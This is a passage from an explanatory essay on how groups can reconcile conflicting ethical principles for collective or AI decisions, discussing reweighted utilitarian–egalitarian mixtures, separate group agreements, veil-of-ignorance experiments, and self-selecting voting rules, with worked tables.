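To correct this, Salas-Molina and colleagues divide each term by the lowest value it can reach on its own. In the forest data they divide the total by 184.17 and the largest gap by 4, so reducing the largest gap by 1 can now offset an increase of up to 46 in the total. The table shows the gaps between the seven people's judgements and the consensus, before and after this reweighting.

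| Values of p | Mean gap: before | after | Variance: before | after | Largest gap: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| infinity | 3.03 | 3.03 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 6.00 | 5.78 |
| 1 and infinity | 1.05 | 1.13 | 2.47 | 1.92 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 and infinity | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
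| 1, 2 and infinity | 1.05 | 1.15 | 2.47 | 1.70 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

Before reweighting, every mixture that includes p = 1 is identical to p = 1 alone. After reweighting, the mixture of 1 and infinity gives the consensus mentioned earlier, which has the smallest possible largest gap and a mean gap only about 7% above the minimum. Neither principle alone would have produced this compromise, though one as good may not exist for other data.

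The researchers also measure balance by the variance of the weighted terms, which falls from 7,936 to almost zero for this mixture. This drop is much weaker evidence than the table, because multiplying both original weights by a thousandth would have cut the variance to about 0.01 without changing the consensus. The smaller term can also have influence even when the terms are unequal. The terms for p = 2 and p = infinity are roughly 22.5 and 4, yet their mixture reached a largest gap of 4 without any reweighting.

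### Equal terms do not give agents equal influence

The reweighted formula has one term for each principle on the list, however many agents hold it. For the same five judgements, mixing p = 1 and p = infinity this way gives a consensus of 0.2 whether four of the five agents are utilitarians or only one is. A lone utilitarian therefore counts as much as four egalitarians together, so the procedure treats the principles equally but not the agents.

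One could multiply each reweighted term by the number of agents who hold the principle. The consensus would then be 0 with four utilitarians, 0.2 with three, and 0.5 with two or one. The agents count equally, but in three of these four cases the result is the larger side's pure principle. A lone egalitarian among four utilitarians has no influence on the result, which the mixture was supposed to prevent.

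Near-identical principles can also give one view extra weight. Suppose three egalitarians name 5, 10 and infinity, which are practically the same principle in the forest data, while three utilitarians all name 1. The egalitarian view then gets three terms and the utilitarian view gets only one. Weighting each principle by its number of supporters solves this particular problem, since each side then has a total weight of three.

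### Separate agreements

The other approach responds to the concern that a single consensus may represent nobody. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2025) describes a society as a set of groups, each with its own value system, and defines two measures for judging a division into groups. *Representativeness* is the average share of an agent's stated comparisons that agree with its group's value system. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups differ.

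In Example 2, if all twenty agents form one group with the ranking E, M, U, nine of them disagree with it on two of the three comparisons, so representativeness is 0.70. Dividing them into groups of eleven and nine raises it to 1, and the two groups' rankings differ on two thirds of the comparisons. Splitting the group of eleven would gain nothing and reduce conciseness to 0, so two groups are clearly the right number here. Every agent then gets its favourite principle, which no procedure that selects one principle for everybody can achieve.

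Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose a method by which agents can find such groups without a central authority. Each agent starts from its personal value system and sets two limits on how far it will concede, one for its scores of the actions and one for its weights on the values. The method then works as follows:

1. Two agents form a link if their scores and their weights are both closer together than the stricter of their limits.
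2. Each agent moves its position some way towards those of the agents it is linked to, and some way back towards its own original view.
3. The agents check their links again, dropping those that are now too long and adding any new ones that are short enough.
4. They repeat this with an ever weaker pull towards their original views, until the agents in each connected group hold the same position.

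An agent concedes less on a value it cares a lot about. The four friends choosing how to travel rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1. A single agreement among all four would rate it at about 3.1, below the mean of 3.5. The second friend, who gives safety a weight of 0.6, counts four times as much as the first, who gives it 0.2.

The method still relies on an ethical principle, which the designer has chosen for every group. Each group ends up with the position that maximises the sum of its members' utilities, and an agent's utility falls with the square of its distance from the group. This is the p = 2 rule with unequal weights. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call their rule a mix of utilitarian and egalitarian, and leave other principles for future work.

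Agents can also end up conceding more than their limits allow. The researchers define an agreement as acceptable if it lies within every member's limits, but the linking rule compares the agents' current positions with each other, not with their original ones. Suppose four agents give an action scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a value they care about equally, and none wants to concede more than 2.5. Each is within 2.5 of its neighbour, so they form a chain. If they move in small steps, all four end up at 4, and the agents that started at 1 and 7 have each conceded 3. Checking the final agreement against the agents' original views would catch this.

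### The two case studies

The first case study uses the value systems of 876 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, the Dutch municipality in the energy data mentioned earlier. The residents evaluated six policies, which the researchers compared on five values. The residents had not said how far they would concede, so the researchers gave everyone the same limits, based on the distances between all pairs of residents. For example, if the limit is the first quartile, a quarter of the pairs are closer together than the limit.

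| Limit on concessions | Number of groups | Average distance between members' scores | Average distance between members' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |

The strictest limit produced one large group and many very small ones, often with a single member. The researchers prefer the median limit, which produced eight groups that disagree sharply. One group ranks becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands first among the six policies, and another ranks it last.

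The second study again uses the European data on religiosity and permissiveness. The agents are countries, and the judgements are about divorce and same-sex couples as parents. Setting the limit at the first quartile gave eleven groups, at the median two, and at the third quartile one. Of the two groups at the median, one is mainly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and leans religious. The other is mainly Western European countries and leans permissive. Surprisingly, the paper reports that the religious group looks more favourably on both divorce and same-sex parents, so the labels may be swapped.

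In both studies, the researchers compared the agents' utilities under separate agreements with those under a single utilitarian consensus (p = 1) and a single egalitarian one (p = infinity). The utilitarian consensus gave Dutch residents the widest range of utilities and served some of them very badly. The egalitarian one kept utilities for the scores between −12.33 and −8, where 0 is a perfect match, but most residents did better under separate agreements. In the European data, splitting the agents into just two groups considerably narrowed the range of utilities.

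Some improvement was almost inevitable, because utility here measures closeness to one's own view, and putting each of the 876 people in their own group would give everyone a perfect score. The method also maximises the utilities used in the comparison, which the two methods it was compared with do not. The useful finding is that a few groups give most of the benefit. In the Dutch data, eight groups gave nearly the same range of utilities as 45.

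Nobody in these studies reported which principle they preferred, and applying the method to principles would bring back the problem of scale. In Example 1, the agent who favours 1.5 is equally far from 1 and 2 on the p scale, but on the 1/p scale it is twice as far from 1 as from 2. With a limit of 0.2 on the 1/p scale, it would join the agent who favours 2 but not the two utilitarians at 1. On the p scale, any limit would group it with both neighbours or neither.

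### The case for a single principle

Nordström and colleagues argue that stakeholders will accept a result as legitimate only if the way of combining their views is understandable, equitable and transparent. A council can explain in one sentence that it puts the worst-off first, but it would find it harder to explain that it minimised total disagreement divided by 184.17 plus the largest disagreement divided by 4. This argument favours only the pure principles, since p = 2.5 is no easier to explain than a mixture. A mixture may even be easier to defend by its results, as in the forest data.

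Consistency is a more serious problem for mixtures. The reweighted formula recalculates the rate at which the largest gap trades against the total for each set of reports. The rate is 46 to 1 in the forest data and 2.4 to 1 for the five judgements. A hospital that used the formula every year might treat the same conflict differently because the number of people consulted had changed. The hospital could fix the rate in advance, but a mixture with fixed weights is itself a rule for combining conflicting judgements, and therefore a single ethical principle. The members would have to agree on the weights, which is the same kind of problem as agreeing on p.

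Baum and Slavkovik make a similar point about AI systems that rely on combining people's preferences. They argue that this "merely relocates" the need to weigh moral considerations against each other, often opaquely. Opaque weighing makes it harder to hold decision-makers accountable. If a hospital has publicly adopted egalitarianism, a patient can point to a decision that neglected the worst-off and demand an explanation. If it follows "both principles", an administrator can justify one decision by the total and another by the worst-off, unless the hospital has published the weights. The survey test by Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in which the mixture was the first choice of only one country, is little help here because it measured closeness to personal values.

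Separate agreements make accountability easier, since each group has a definite position that its members can hold it to. The agreements are inconsistent with each other, but that is often harmless. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if one group predominates in each. When most people in an area want its policy, residents have little reason to complain that the next area has a different one.

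Two groups that share a hospital can't always follow separate principles. The city could divide the money in proportion to the groups' sizes, but an intensive care unit with one free bed can't admit patients by two principles at once. If each group had its own beds, two equally sick patients could fare differently because they belong to different groups. A mixture of the principles is better suited to such decisions because it always produces one answer for everybody.

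The Lycksele forest was one such case. Nordström and colleagues divided the stakeholders into four groups, represented by five timber producers, one reindeer herder, four environmentalists and fourteen recreationists. They found a consensus within each group and used it to rank twelve plans for the forest. But the 13,000 hectares needed a single plan, so they had to combine the four rankings. To do that, they had to choose a weight for each group and a balance between the majority's interests and the minority's. Forming groups had reduced the number of parties from 24 to four, but they still had to choose between the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule.

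## Can discussion behind a veil of ignorance produce an agreed principle?

A group could also talk until everyone accepts the same principle, but people may argue for whatever suits them. To prevent this, John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choose principles as if behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), the people Rawls imagines know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, gender, talents, generation, religion or conception of the good. Because they could end up in any position, even selfish people would have a reason to choose principles that are fair to everyone.

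### One veil, two principles

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, but he and Rawls drew opposite conclusions from it. Suppose you must choose one of these four societies before learning which income class you will be in.

| Income class | Chance | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Society 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $35,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
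| Medium high | 10% | $30,000 | $28,000 | $18,000 | $28,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $25,000 | $26,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $20,000 | $24,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Low | 10% | $13,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| Average | | $23,550 | $24,500 | $15,500 | $22,700 |

Harsanyi treats a moral judgement about a society as the choice a person would make if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. A rational person facing a risk maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. With an equal chance of being anyone, expected utility equals the society's average utility. If utility rose in proportion to income, the person would choose Society 2.

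Rawls denies that people behind the veil can rely on probabilities, since they have no evidence about how likely they are to end up in each position. They are also choosing for life, and for their descendants. A gamble might leave them in a position they could not accept, while gains above a decent minimum matter much less to them. He concludes that they should compare the worst position in each society and choose Society 4. This choice follows his "difference principle", which is to make the worst-off as well off as possible. He also holds that gains to some people can't simply make up for severe losses to others.

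Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone who looked only at the worst possible outcome could never cross a street. The philosopher R. M. Hare objected that Rawls's reasons support insuring against calamity, which requires an adequate minimum but not the highest possible one. A weak point in Harsanyi's own argument is that he treats one person's loss and another's gain like two possible outcomes for a single person, a comparison Rawls rejects.

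Attitudes to risk may therefore decide the result. Howe and Roemer (1981) modelled the choice as a game and found that moderately cautious people would guarantee a minimum income and otherwise leave incomes unlimited.

How much the veil hides also matters for a group that disagrees about principles. If it hides only people's positions, Alice is still an egalitarian and Charlie is still a utilitarian. If it also hides their conceptions of the good, it probably hides much of the basis for their preferences among principles, and the result no longer comes from those preferences. Experimenters can create only the first kind of veil.

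### Groups that had to agree

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987), groups of students did reach agreement behind such a veil, but not on Rawls's principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe the full series of 98 experiments, which they and their colleagues ran in Maryland, Florida, Manitoba and Warsaw. Each group had five students, who read about four principles:

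- Maximise the lowest income, which represented Rawls's view.
- Maximise the average income, which represented Harsanyi's.
- Maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum income (a "floor constraint").
- Maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes (a "range constraint").

Anyone who chose one of the last two also had to name a dollar amount. In the basic version, the students took a test on the principles, and then each made four choices from tables like the one above, which comes from the experiment. They drew lots for an income class and received $1 for every $10,000 of income.

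The group then discussed which principle to adopt, usually for about 25 minutes. Students could propose other principles, though the rules excluded strict equality because it might not be achievable. Ending the discussion and adopting a principle each required a unanimous secret ballot. The adopted principle then determined which pay distribution was used, from a set the students had not seen, and each student drew an income class at random. If the group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

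In ten experiments the researchers imposed a principle. The other 88 groups made their own choice, five of them by majority vote.

| Result | Groups |
|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 63 |
| Maximum average income | 10 |
| Range constraint | 7 |
| Highest minimum income | 1 |
| No agreement | 7 |

Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991), who ran the Polish experiments, report that most groups agreed on a principle, but not on Rawls's difference principle. All seven failures to agree were in Warsaw, where groups had to vote after five minutes and the session ended at the first impasse. Bond and Park (1991), Jackson and Hill (1995), and de la Cruz-Doña and Martina (2000) also required unanimity. The literature as a whole gives the difference principle little support.

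The students' discussions show that a floor appealed to many of them because they wanted to protect people from hunger without weakening the incentive to work. One wanted to be rich, but without "the feeling that there are people hungry".

### Living under the principle

A principle that seems fair behind the veil may seem less fair to someone who has to pay for it, so in 28 of the experiments students worked under their group's principle for three rounds. They earned money for each spelling mistake they corrected, and paid taxes or received transfers as the principle required. Eighteen of the groups had chosen their principle, while the other ten had a floor of $9,900 imposed on them.

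Support for the floor constraint hardly changed after students worked under it. Of the 105 students in those groups, 68 ranked it first before the work and 66 did afterwards. Average output rose more in groups that had chosen their principle than in groups that had not.

| Corrections per student | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| All students, principle chosen | 5.82 | 7.02 |
| All students, principle imposed | 5.70 | 6.02 |
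| Recipients of transfers, principle chosen | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Recipients of transfers, principle imposed | 3.20 | 3.05 |

Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that taking part in the choice made people more productive, especially those at the bottom, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Across all students, the difference in the last round was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.074). It was significant among recipients, but the researchers classified students by their net transfers over all three rounds, so a student who worked less hard in the last round was more likely to count as a recipient. Only 21 students in the imposed groups were recipients. The evidence that support was stable is stronger, at least over three short rounds with small sums of money.

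### How much did the groups agree on?

A floor constraint can select very different societies, depending on where the floor is set. In the table of four societies, a floor of $12,000 or less selects Society 2, as maximising the average does. A floor above $12,000 and up to $13,000 selects Society 1. Any higher floor selects Society 4, as Rawls's principle does, because the experiment's rules replaced an unattainable floor with the highest available one. Two groups could therefore both adopt a floor constraint and still choose societies as different as those Harsanyi and Rawls would choose.

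The 61 floors that Frohlich and Oppenheimer list run from $2,000 to $24,000. Applying them to the four societies gives the following choices.

| Groups | Society 2 (highest average) | Society 1 | Society 4 (highest minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 in North America | 38 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 in Poland | 1 | 0 | 8 |

With these options, most North American groups would have chosen the one with the highest average, and most Polish groups the one that was best for the worst-off. The exact split means little because the real payments came from other distributions, but the example shows how much groups can disagree while using the same label.

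The floor also varied with the members' political opinions. Their support for redistribution, which the researchers measured in a questionnaire at the end, explained 44% of the variation. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that the right floor depends on a society's circumstances, and that it is natural for people to bargain over it. That is reasonable, but a council dividing a hospital budget can't apply a floor until it has agreed on the amount.

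The experiment is also a poor test of Harsanyi's view, because he wanted to maximise average utility, not average income. Suppose utility is the square root of income. If half a society earns $10,000 and half earns $90,000, average income is $50,000 and average utility is 200. If everyone earns $45,000, average income is lower but average utility is higher, at about 212. A follower of Harsanyi could therefore vote for an income floor.

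No value on the p scale can represent a floor constraint, which gives absolute priority to people below a threshold and none to people above it. A group that could choose only a value of p could not have adopted the principle that 63 of these groups chose.

### Did discussion produce the agreement?

Just before the discussion, 236 of 409 students already ranked the floor constraint first, and afterwards 287 did. In the groups with an imposed principle, which had no discussion, 25 of 50 ranked the floor constraint first both before and after the researchers announced the imposed principle. Discussion therefore seems to have changed some students' rankings, though the figures don't show whether those students were persuaded or wanted to conform.

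But the floor constraint would have done well without any discussion. If students with these preferences were put into random groups of five, about 64% of the groups would have a majority for it before anyone spoke. Of the 81 groups that made a decision, 78% adopted it. These groups had an easier task than the agents in Example 2, because the majority's favourite was usually also the natural compromise.

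In 56 of the 76 groups that voted unanimously for a principle, at least one member preferred a different one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that Rawls required people only to reach a workable political consensus, not to prefer the same principle.

A unanimity rule protects minorities by giving every member a veto, but how well it protects them depends on what happens if talks fail. In these experiments, a group that failed to agree faced a random distribution and perhaps a longer session. With only about $40 at stake, a student who slightly preferred another principle had little reason to hold out. If failure instead meant keeping the current rule, members who liked that rule could block any change.

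The course of a discussion could also affect a group's choice. In one group, a member said he was looking down on society like a god and wanted to maximise the average, though as an individual he would have chosen a range constraint. The group adopted his view. Another group chose complete equality because its five members trusted one another to work hard, but they said they would never choose it for a large society. Both arguments are about fairness, but the second is about fairness among five people rather than across a whole society.

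How the researchers presented the choice may also have affected the result. In some versions, they credited each student with $40 and asked the group to choose a principle for distributing losses. They expected this to make the floor more attractive. Yet 6 of these 22 groups maximised the average, compared with 2 of the 35 groups that divided gains and reached agreement. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, finds that some biases known from risky decisions also affect judgements of fair distribution. The result would fit one such pattern, that people often take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. The evidence is weak, though, because the numbers are small and the two versions were not spread evenly across the universities.

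### Choosing alone behind a veil

Later studies often asked individuals to choose without discussion. In *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, Swope, Cadigan and colleagues had people divide money and found that those behind a veil were less risk-averse than Rawls's theory implies. Traub and colleagues (2005) found that 9% of their subjects followed the difference principle, and Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) found 13.7%.

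Weidinger, McKee and colleagues found more support for helping the worst-off in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees. The assistant could focus on raising the group's total harvest or on helping the worst-off. People who did not know their own position in the group chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice once they knew their position, even if they had a selfish reason to change it.

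This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the options were different. Someone who wants to guarantee a minimum and then raise the total might well choose Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off if the only alternative is to maximise the total, but could reject it if the list included a floor constraint.

Weidinger and colleagues also found that concern for fairness explained participants' choices better than attitudes to risk or political orientation did. Participants therefore seem to have chosen the principle they thought fair. If so, the veil did not work quite as Harsanyi and Rawls describe, because both derive fair principles from what self-interested people would choose under uncertainty.

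In the study, the veil raised the share of individuals who chose one option, but that doesn't show that a group reached agreement. Google DeepMind (2023), where most of the researchers worked, nevertheless describes the veil as a way to find consensus in a group with diverse opinions. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they had tested only one kind of task and that results might differ in other regions and cultures.

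*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts the experiment with groups of five by replacing the human participants with AI agents. *Justice After Identity* suggests such agents might be suitable because a language model has no personal class or race to set aside, whereas a wealthy person behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person. But it stresses that these models depend on human cultural data. If several agents learned from much the same texts, their agreement would be weak evidence that people with different views could agree.

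### Survey answers are not choices behind a veil

To rule out false reports, Trevorrow and Ajmeri assumed that all respondents to the European Social Survey answered behind a veil of ignorance.

The respondents' answers are doubtful evidence of what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. The respondents knew their own incomes when they said whether differences in living standards should be small, and the question didn't ask them to set that knowledge aside. Weidinger and colleagues found that people who know their position choose differently from people who don't.

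The method also doesn't need such a strong assumption to rule out lying. The respondents had no reason to think their answers would determine a value of p, so most of them probably had no strategic reason to lie. But an honest answer can still reflect self-interest. A poor respondent may sincerely believe that differences in living standards should be small, partly because she would benefit.

In this method, the same people also say how much they value tradition and pleasure. Rawls's veil would hide those values from them. If the veil hid only their social position, they could still favour whichever principle served their values.

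## Who chooses the rule that chooses the principle?

The students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments could choose almost any principle, but the experimenters had already decided that most groups must choose it by unanimous ballot. Any group needs a rule for choosing before it can begin, and that rule often embodies one of the principles in dispute.

In Example 2, the utilitarian method of minimising total disagreement selects E, and the egalitarian method of minimising the largest disagreement selects M. An egalitarian therefore has to choose between voting for the method that follows her principle and voting for the one that selects it.

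The group could vote on the method, but it would need a rule for that vote too. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) described the same problem with choosing a political constitution in *The Calculus of Consent* and called it "infinite regression".

### Rules that choose themselves

One way to stop the regress is to find a rule that would win a vote held under that same rule. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls such a rule self-selective. Koray assumes that agents care only about results, so someone who prefers E to M also prefers any rule that selects E to any rule that selects M.

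The Borda count fails this test in Example 2. It selects M, while plurality voting selects E, so eleven agents prefer plurality and nine prefer Borda. With only two options, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote, so it selects plurality. Convergence voting fails the test in the same way. The Borda count would pass if a third rule that selects U were added, because the agents would then rank the three rules exactly as they rank M, E and U.

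Koray requires a rule to choose itself over the rivals on any finite list, whatever the agents' preferences, so that the result doesn't depend on which rivals are listed. He proves that, with three or more options, the only neutral and unanimous rules that meet this requirement are dictatorships.

The reason is that for each principle on a list, there is some rule that selects it. Suppose a rule selects M from a long list. A vote between that rule and one that selects another principle is in effect a vote between M and that principle, so the original rule chooses itself only if it also selects M from the pair. The same holds for every shorter list that includes M, so dropping losing options must never change the winner. This brings back independence of irrelevant alternatives, and with it Arrow's theorem. A dictatorship passes easily because the dictator has no reason to prefer another rule.

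Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, consider the demand too strong because a rule must survive comparison even with rules that no society would consider using. They let the group exclude rules that sometimes select an option when everyone prefers another. Under their conditions, this adds only one kind of rule to the dictatorships. Such a rule removes every option that everyone likes less than some other option, then picks whichever remaining option a fixed agent likes least. In Example 2, only M and E remain, so a rule built around one of the eleven egalitarians would select M. A group would seem to have little reason to want such a rule.

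Even where rules do choose themselves, that may settle nothing. Koray and Slinko give an example with nineteen voters and four options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

The Borda count selects a, any Condorcet method selects b, plurality selects d, and plurality with a runoff between the top two selects c. Because each rule selects a different option, voters who judge the rules by their outcomes rank them in the same order as the options. Each of the four rules therefore selects itself when it is used to choose among them.

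*Constitutionally consistent voting rules over single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya, 2019) gives a more encouraging result for single-peaked preferences. Under its definition, a rule is consistent if it gives the same outcome whether the group applies it to the options or to a list of rules that includes it. The median is consistent, but so are the rules that always take the lowest or the highest report. In Example 1, the median would select 1.5, the lowest-report rule 1 and the highest-report rule infinity, so a consistent rule can still heavily favour one end of the scale.

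All of this assumes that people care only about results. Koray and Slinko mention Houy's work on people who value rules for their own sake and may, for example, object to dictatorship even when it would benefit them. Such preferences could break the link between voting on rules and voting on options, but the group would still need a rule for combining them.

### Rules that nobody can vote out

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) require only that a rule survive once it is in place. They study groups that decide between the status quo and a change, where the rule is a threshold, the number of votes a change needs to pass. Members don't yet know which changes they will support, but each knows how likely they are to support one. A threshold is "self-stable" if, when it is used to vote on its own replacement, no other threshold could get enough votes.

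In one example, four of ten voters each have a 1% chance of supporting a change, and the other six each have a 99% chance. The cautious four prefer a threshold of 8, and the eager six prefer 4. The six don't want it any lower because, if only three people support a change, each of the six has slightly less than a 50% chance of being among them.

Only thresholds of 7 and 8 are stable. Under the ordinary majority threshold of 6, the six can vote to lower the threshold to 4, but the cautious four then have enough votes to raise it again.

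Some groups have no stable voting threshold. Barberà and Jackson describe five voters, three with a 1/2 chance of supporting a change, one with a 3/8 chance and one with a 3/16 chance. Their favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 votes.

| Current threshold | Who can replace it |
|---|---|
| 1 | All five, who want it higher |
| 2 | The last two, who prefer 3 |
| 3 | The first three, who prefer 2 |
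| 4 | The first four, who prefer 3 |
| 5 | All five, who want it lower |

This group could go back and forth between 2 and 3 indefinitely. A separate rule for changing the rule prevents this. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule is always stable if changing it requires unanimity, because there is always at least one member who doesn't want the threshold raised and at least one who doesn't want it lowered.

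A two-thirds requirement is not always enough to protect a threshold. In a group of sixteen with five cautious voters and eleven eager ones, the eleven have more than two thirds of the votes and can lower it. A threshold is especially fragile when a smaller majority can change it. California required two thirds of the vote to approve school bonds, but allowed voters to change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour.

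This supports making the procedure for choosing an ethical principle harder to change than the decisions taken under it. Otherwise, whoever loses under the principle has a reason to reopen the procedure. But stability is a weak reason to adopt a procedure. Requiring unanimity to change the procedure would also protect a voting threshold that favours a few members, as long as every alternative is worse for at least one of them. Barberà and Jackson say they aim to explain which constitutions last, not which are better.

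### Unanimity at the start

Buchanan and Tullock would end the regress by requiring everyone to agree on the founding rule. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that only unanimity ensures that a group can never make a member worse off without that member's consent. Under majority rule, the losers have to accept the decision and can't claim compensation.

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock don't recommend unanimity for every decision, because bargaining until everyone agrees takes too much time and effort. Members who don't know whether they will usually be in the majority or the minority may all agree to decide later questions by majority vote, since each expects the easier bargaining to outweigh the losses from votes that go against them. This resembles choosing behind a veil of ignorance, except that the members really don't know their future position. The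 argument is weaker for ethical principles, because a committed utilitarian in a group of egalitarians already knows she will be in the minority.

Compensation can make unanimity easier to reach. If a factory's smoke does its neighbours more harm than the cost of a filter, they can pay for the filter and everybody gains. It is less clear what could compensate someone for living under a principle she considers unjust, and many people would see an offer to pay for her vote as a bribe.

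Unanimity also favours the principle the group already has. In Example 2, a group that starts with U can move only to M, and a group that starts with E keeps E. So the consensus depends on the starting principle, which somebody also has to choose.

A group could settle for near-unanimity, say eighteen votes out of twenty, so that one or two members can't hold out for concessions. The results in Example 2 would be the same. But Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on everyone's consent, and a group that drops this condition needs another reason for choosing eighteen votes over seventeen.

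### Voting on rules until they agree

The regress would also end if, after enough rounds of voting on rules, every rule led to the same principle. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (Suzuki and Horita, 2017) studies groups with a short menu of acceptable rules. The group can use these rules to choose an option, to choose the rule for choosing an option, to choose the rule for choosing that rule, and so on.

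Suppose the menu in Example 2 contains plurality, the Borda count and anti-plurality, which selects the option that the fewest people rank last. The table shows which principle each rule ultimately leads to.

| What the group votes on | Plurality | Borda | Anti-plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | E | M | M |
| Rules for choosing a principle | E | E | M |
| Rules for choosing those rules | E | E | E |

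In the second row, Borda and anti-plurality both lead to M, so the agents are indifferent between them. The eleven egalitarians are assumed to rank anti-plurality higher, and the nine to rank Borda higher. Plurality then gets 22 Borda points, anti-plurality 20 and Borda 18, so the Borda count selects plurality, which leads to E. In the third row, plurality and Borda are equivalent, and everyone is assumed to rank plurality higher.

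If all twenty agents instead rank Borda above anti-plurality in the second row, the Borda count selects itself with 29 points and still leads to M. The row is then the same as the first, and this repetition can continue forever. Suzuki and Horita say that a set of preferences converges if at least one way of breaking such ties leads to agreement, so convergence shows that agreement is possible but doesn't guarantee that the group will reach it.

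No way of breaking ties helps when three rules select three different options and each keeps selecting itself at every level, as in the example with nineteen voters. Suzuki and Horita report that this deadlock has a small probability in a large society with the menu above. They also find menus that always converge in large groups with three options, leaving aside exact ties. One consists of the Borda count, the Hare method (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and Black's method (which selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count).

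When the rules disagree about only two options, the series of votes constructed in the proof ends with the option the majority prefers. In Example 2, this solution to the regress gives the nine the same result as majority rule, so they would have little reason to accept it.

### A p that selects itself

A group can also apply self-selection to the p scale. The distance formula that Lera-Leri and colleagues use for value systems can combine reports about p, but it requires a value of p to do so. The group could therefore look for a value of p that the formula returns when given that same value.

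This test uses q = 1 − 1/p instead of p. The value of q runs from 0 for the utilitarian principle to 1 for the egalitarian one, and p = 2 gives the midpoint, 0.5. Suppose five agents report q as 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, and a mirror-image group reports 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. A principle passes if its q equals the group's consensus.

| p | q | Consensus of first group | Consensus of mirror group |
|---|---|---|---|
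| 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 2.87 | 0.65 | 0.35 | **0.65** |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| infinity | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first group, only p = 1 passes, because at every higher p the consensus is below q. In the mirror group, the consensus starts above q and ends below it, crossing it at about q = 0.65, or p = 2.87.

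There is always at least one solution. The consensus lies between the lowest and highest reports, so it can't be below 0 or above 1. At the utilitarian end, where q is 0, the consensus is at least as high as q. At the egalitarian end, where q is 1, it is at most as high. Both change smoothly as p increases, so they must be equal somewhere. (If an even number of agents leaves several equally good consensuses at p = 1, the argument uses the one that the formula approaches as p falls to 1.)

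The test has some attractive features. If everyone names the same principle, the consensus is that principle at every p, so only that principle passes. In Example 1, the solution is about p = 1.51, very close to the median of 1.5.

But it treats the utilitarian and egalitarian ends differently. Three complete utilitarians out of five are enough to select the utilitarian principle, while three complete egalitarians, even with a fourth agent at 0.8, get only p = 2.87. The consensus at p = 1 is 0 whenever more than half of the agents report 0, but the consensus at p = infinity is 1 only if every agent reports 1. A single dissenter can therefore block the egalitarian principle but not the utilitarian one.

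A group made up only of complete utilitarians and complete egalitarians shows how large this bias is. Let r be the number of egalitarians for each utilitarian, and let c be the consensus. For p above 1, the formula minimises r(1 − c)^p + c^p, which gives

c / (1 − c) = r^(1/(p − 1))

A principle passes if c = 1 − 1/p. The left-hand side is then p − 1, so

(p − 1)^(p − 1) = r

With four egalitarians for each utilitarian, p = 3 passes, since 2² = 4. Passing p = 4 requires 27 egalitarians for each utilitarian, p = 5 requires 256, and p = 10 requires 9⁹, or about 387 million.

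A utilitarian majority can also produce several answers. With eleven complete utilitarians and nine complete egalitarians, p = 1, p = 1.08 and p = 1.77 all pass. If the group starts with some p, calculates the consensus, and repeats the calculation with the p it gets, the result depends on the starting value. The group ends at 1 if it started below 1.08 and at 1.77 if it started above.

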